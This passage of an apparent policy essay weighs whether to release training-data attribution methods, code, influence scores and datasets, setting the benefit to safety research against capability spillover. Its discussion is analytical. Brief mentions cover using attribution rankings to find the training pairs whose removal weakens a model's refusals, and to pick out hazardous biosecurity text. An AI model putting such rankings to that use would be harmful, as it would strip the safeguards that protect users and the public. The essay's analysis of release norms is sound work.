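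Quirke and colleagues did not release the "final artifacts", which presumably include the fine-tuned model and the full set of token scores. They add that the model is no more capable than the Deep Ignorance models trained on unfiltered data. This is a good reason to think releasing the model would have done little harm, but it doesn't apply to the scores. A safety team could use the scores to build a better filter, but someone else could use them to pick out the most instructive text. They also mention in their ethics statement that reweighting the hazardous tokens improves accuracy on the test, although the case study reports only the filtering results.

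Withholding the scores keeps them from people who lack the skill or hardware to compute their own. Anyone else who has the model and the texts can repeat the work, because the library and the training settings are public. As an example of how to use Bergson, the paper includes a short configuration file for ranking a public pre-training collection by its influence on questions from the same biosecurity benchmark. Restricting access to the hazardous texts would give stronger protection, since users can rank only the data they have.

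The decision also does not limit capability spillover. Withholding biosecurity scores makes one dangerous skill slightly harder to acquire, but any general improvement in model training would come from the library, which is public.

### Methods and code

Safety researchers and capability developers get the same thing from a paper that describes a method, and nobody can recall an idea once people have read it. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, describe a method that either group might want. Most attribution methods score a set of documents by adding up the individual scores, so two near-copies of a useful document count twice. GRASP subtracts a penalty when documents would push the model in the same direction:

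value of a set ≈ sum of relevance scores − λ × (length of the combined push)².

Suppose each document has a relevance of 1 and λ is 0.2. Two copies that both push along (1, 0) have a combined push of (2, 0), with a squared length of 4, so the pair is worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2. Two different documents that push along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a combined push of (1, 1), with a squared length of 2, so they are worth 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. On a model with 50 million parameters, GRASP's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.361 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.174 for the best earlier method tested. A safety team could use GRASP to predict the effect of deleting a group of documents, and a developer could use it to avoid paying to train on near-duplicates.

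Optimised code is most useful to people who could not have written it themselves. Bergson gained support for MAGIC in March 2026, and by June *Small edits, large models* (2026) had used it, along with TrackStar, to study how advocacy on Wikipedia affects the values of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores depended on the order in which the model saw the documents, so the researchers ran MAGIC with five orders and trusted a document's rank only if it recurred in a substantial share of the runs. A less careful user of the same code might attribute a behaviour to the wrong document, so a safe release should include good documentation.

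Publishing code for tracing behaviour but withholding code for selecting training data would achieve little, because a programmer with the scores needs only to drop the lowest-scoring examples. In the dattri-LLM library, Liu and colleagues reduced the job to a few lines that attach to an existing training program. Deleting a public repository doesn't remove other people's copies of the code, and a permissive licence such as Bergson's lets them go on sharing and changing it.

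### Demonstrations at a new scale

When Chang and colleagues searched the whole of C4, other developers learned that such a search was possible, even though they didn't have Google's code. This could lead laboratories that had underestimated attribution to invest in it, and removing the paper could not undo that.

Safety researchers gain more from what the search finds, such as the difference between passages that state a fact and passages that affect the model's answer. A team worried about competitors could publish such findings and say little about cost or the effect on training, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the work.

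It would be harder to decide whether to publish a demonstration that solved the whole problem. In the discussion of the 2023 post by Hobbhahn and LawrenceC, one participant asked whether others would publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network. A supporter of publication called the case unclear, because the main benefit of publishing is faster interpretability research, and such a tool would have more or less finished that research. This reasoning only partly applies to accurate attribution for a full pre-training run, because every safety team would still need the method to examine its own models.

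### Data-selection recipes

A recipe gives the target, the scoring method, the amount of data to keep and the resulting improvement in the model. Capability developers can use it immediately. Min and colleagues used GRASP to choose data for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, was 34.0 per cent, compared with 32.0 per cent for random data, and loss on general web text fell from 2.964 to 2.942. These gains are small, as are most published gains for pre-training.

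A recipe for using these tools to improve capabilities gives safety researchers little direct help, but they learn from it how large the capability gain is, and the argument about release depends on that. A team could publish the size of the gain, with fair comparisons, and keep the settings private. As with other partial releases, readers would have to take the result on trust.

### Negative results

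Failed experiments are the easiest to justify publishing. Rosser and Lee found that filtering left most of a chat model's habits in place. Publishing that result may stop a developer from relying on a repair that doesn't work. Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions had limited faithfulness, and warned that users could remove harmless data or overlook harmful data.

Publishing negative results also helps capability developers. Fan and Jaggi's results, for example, show that some selection methods need more computing time than they save. But this mostly spares developers a mistake that their own tests would have revealed. If a negative result exposes a weakness in a safeguard already in use, a short delay in publishing makes sense while the developer fixes it.

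Matlin and colleagues want researchers to record the hypothesis, checkpoint, attribution method and outcome of each test, so that negative findings accumulate. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an idea about the data was wrong or the attribution scores were inaccurate. Publishing failures also makes it harder to report results selectively. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) suggests that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a claim and ignore negative results from the others.

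### Scores and gradient stores

A table of influence scores covers only the behaviours its makers chose, but anyone with a gradient store and the matching model can compute new scores, for example to find which documents raise a model's programming score. A team that wants to help safety research without offering a general tool for data selection can therefore publish scores for harmful behaviours and keep the store private. It could also answer queries through a website, which it can monitor or shut down, unlike files that people have already downloaded.

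Published scores are of uncertain use to someone training a different model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influence models consistently across scale. Coalson and colleagues found that toxic tokens chosen using a small model carried over to larger models trained on the same corpus, but Paulo and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models from different families. Scores may carry over best to larger models with a similar design and the same training data.

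Scores can also go out of date. Matlin and colleagues distinguish what a document contributed in the past from what it would add now. A page that taught a model long division may be worthless once the model can divide, while an advanced text becomes useful only after the model has learned the basics. They conclude that a ranking loses its value once the training run it describes is over. If they are right, a general rule for choosing data, like those they hope to derive from rankings, could improve capabilities more than a published table of scores.

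Privacy is a separate concern. Min and colleagues warn that releasing detailed score tables or raw influential examples can expose sensitive text or help people work out what a private corpus contains. The risk is smaller with a public corpus.

Goodfire used public data to trace the fault in OLMo 2. It published scores for ten of the highest- and lowest-ranked preference pairs, shortened the explicit text, and linked each pair to its entry in the public data set so that readers can judge whether the pairs are mislabelled. Withholding the scores would have protected little, because anyone who has built the probe can rank the whole set for about $30.

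Rankings like these could help someone weaken a model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) notes that an attacker could use its method to find training pairs whose removal would damage a model's refusals. It treats the need for full model access as a limit on this threat. Everyone has that access to fully open models such as Olmo, but an attacker could also just fine-tune the model on harmful answers.

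### Datasets and models

People can use a finished dataset or model without knowing anything about attribution, so more people can use them than can use code or scores. Hosts can take the files down, but copies will remain. It is often easier to tell who will benefit from these products because they are so specific.

Kowal and colleagues produced a selection of the safest OpenAssistant conversations and a set of the examples that made models most "evil". Publishing the safe conversations would help safety and save some computing power. Researchers might want the "evil" examples for testing safeguards, but they could request them privately, and few other people have a good reason to download them.

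### How the positions would judge each release

The table applies the three positions to each kind of release. "Present evidence" means that attribution improves general training only modestly and that good public libraries already exist. The last column assumes that attribution greatly improves training and that the release would give much of that gain to developers who otherwise lack it.

| Release | Supporters of openness | Supporters of holding back | Case by case, on present evidence | Case by case, if the capability gain is large |
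|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method in a paper | Publish | Keep closed if it could significantly advance capabilities | Publish | **Reverses** for a major advance |
| Optimised code | Publish | Share within a trusted network | Publish | **Reverses** if nothing public is as good |
| Demonstration at a new scale | Publish | Keep closed if it would attract competitors | Publish, with tests of accuracy | **Reverses** |
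| Data-selection recipe | Publish | Keep closed | Publish if the gain is small | **Reverses** |
| Negative results | Publish | Publish most | Publish | Still publish |
| Scores for harmful behaviours | Publish, with checks for privacy and misuse | Share with safety teams | Publish unless they concern a dangerous skill | Mostly unchanged |
| Gradient store | Publish if the corpus is public | Keep closed | Offer queries or publish | **Reverses**: limit to trusted users |
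| Cleaned dataset or safer model | Publish | Publish if it adds little capability | Publish | **Reverses** if it is also much more capable |
| Dataset or model that concentrates harm | Share on request | Keep closed | Share on request | Unchanged |

Supporters of holding back might still publish some work. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares reserves secrecy for insights that could significantly advance capabilities. Supporters of openness might make exceptions for dangerous skills, since they argued for publishing tools for understanding models, not lists of hazardous text.

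Under the earlier comparison of what a release adds to safety and to capabilities, some decisions to publish would reverse if attribution improved training more than expected. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a library advances safety research by three months and capabilities by one. If attribution improves training five times as much as expected, the capability gain becomes five months and the library should stay private. A negative result that advances safety by two months and capabilities by a tenth of a month would still be worth publishing, because its capability gain would rise only to half a month. But a larger benefit would also give companies more reason to build their own version of the library. If the share of the gain due to the release then fell to a fifth of its previous level, the release would advance capabilities by only one month, and the library should be published.

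The gain from attribution might grow as models get larger. A commenter on Soares's post described an argument that larger models make trial and error more expensive, which could push researchers to look to interpretability for improvements instead. The argument also applies to training data, because a company that can't afford to test 50 data mixtures on a full-sized model would value a method that predicts the best one.

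People who agree on an estimate might still disagree about what to publish. One participant in the 2023 debate guessed that norms about publishing could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10 per cent. Over five years that is about six months, which 1a3orn was willing to accept in return for good public tools. The participant thought a change of that sort would meaningfully shift the chance of human extinction.

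### What attribution papers say about harm

Few attribution researchers discuss this trade-off in print. This claim is based on what 12 attribution papers from 2026 say about ethics or social impact. Three were chosen in advance, and nine came from four full-text searches of preprints posted since January 2025 for wording about ethics, impact or dual use. None of the 12 mentions faster general progress in AI capabilities as a possible harm, even though the searches favoured papers that discuss harm. The sample is too small to represent the field.

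Mistaken or dishonest claims about influence are the most common concern. *DataDignity* (2026) warns against treating a high score as proof that a document caused an output. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mentions overconfident decisions about ownership and payment, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) urges caution in using scores to settle copyright disputes. Sindlinger and colleagues add unfair payment, unwarranted blame, deliberate manipulation of data and harmful requests to remove it. The paper on alignment between methods warns that people may choose a method to suit their claim. Min and colleagues concentrate on privacy, copyright and licences.

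Three other papers come closer to discussing capabilities, but they focus on particular dangers. Quirke and colleagues write about biosecurity, Matlin and colleagues about poisoning and the concentration of harmful skills, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* about weakened refusals.

The remaining three papers name no harms. Li and colleagues list only benefits. Kowal and colleagues use a standard statement that their work may have many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Liu and colleagues include statements on their use of AI and on reproducibility, but no ethics or impact statement in the main paper.

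Three of the 12 papers list better data curation as a benefit. Curation can mean removing toxic text or choosing data that makes a model more capable, so the benefit these papers list may include the capability gains that worry supporters of secrecy.

Conference rules may partly explain the lack of warnings about capability spillover. Under the checklist guidelines from NeurIPS (2022), a leading machine-learning conference, researchers should point out any direct path to a harmful use, but someone who develops a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. Li and colleagues' paper includes similar guidance in its checklist. A researcher could reasonably conclude that a ranking of hazardous biology texts needs a warning but a general method for improving training doesn't. The lack of warnings is therefore weak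 evidence that attribution researchers have considered capability spillover and dismissed it.

A more informative statement would include how much the method improves general performance over an ordinary quality filter with the same total compute, and the best public tool that already does the job. Researchers who have compared their method with others will already have much of this information.
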